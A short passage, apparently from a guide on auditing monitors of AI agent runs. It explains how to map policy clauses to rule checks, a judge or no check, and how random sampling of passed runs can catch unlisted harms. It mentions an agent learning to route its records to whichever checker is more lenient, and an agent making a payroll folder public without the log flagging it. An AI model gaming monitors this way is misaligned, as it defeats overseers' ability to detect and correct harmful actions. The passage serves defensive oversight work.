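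A buyer can guard against this by asking for a list of every clause in the policy that shows whether a rule, a judge or nobody checks it. The buyer should negotiate about the clauses that nobody checks. The labelling function can also send some cases to a judge by returning "unknown" when it can't settle a label. The company should track how often this happens, because an agent or an attacker might learn to produce records that go to the judge when the judge is more lenient than the rules, or to the rules when they are more lenient.

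To find harmful conduct that matches no clause, someone has to read a random sample of the runs that the monitor passed, because neither the list nor the "unknown" label helps with such cases. If 1% of the passed runs contain a harmful action that no rule mentions, a reader who checks 300 of them has about a 95% chance of seeing at least one. The reader needs to know what the company cares about and has to look at the whole run, because the log will not mark the public link to the payroll folder as unusual.
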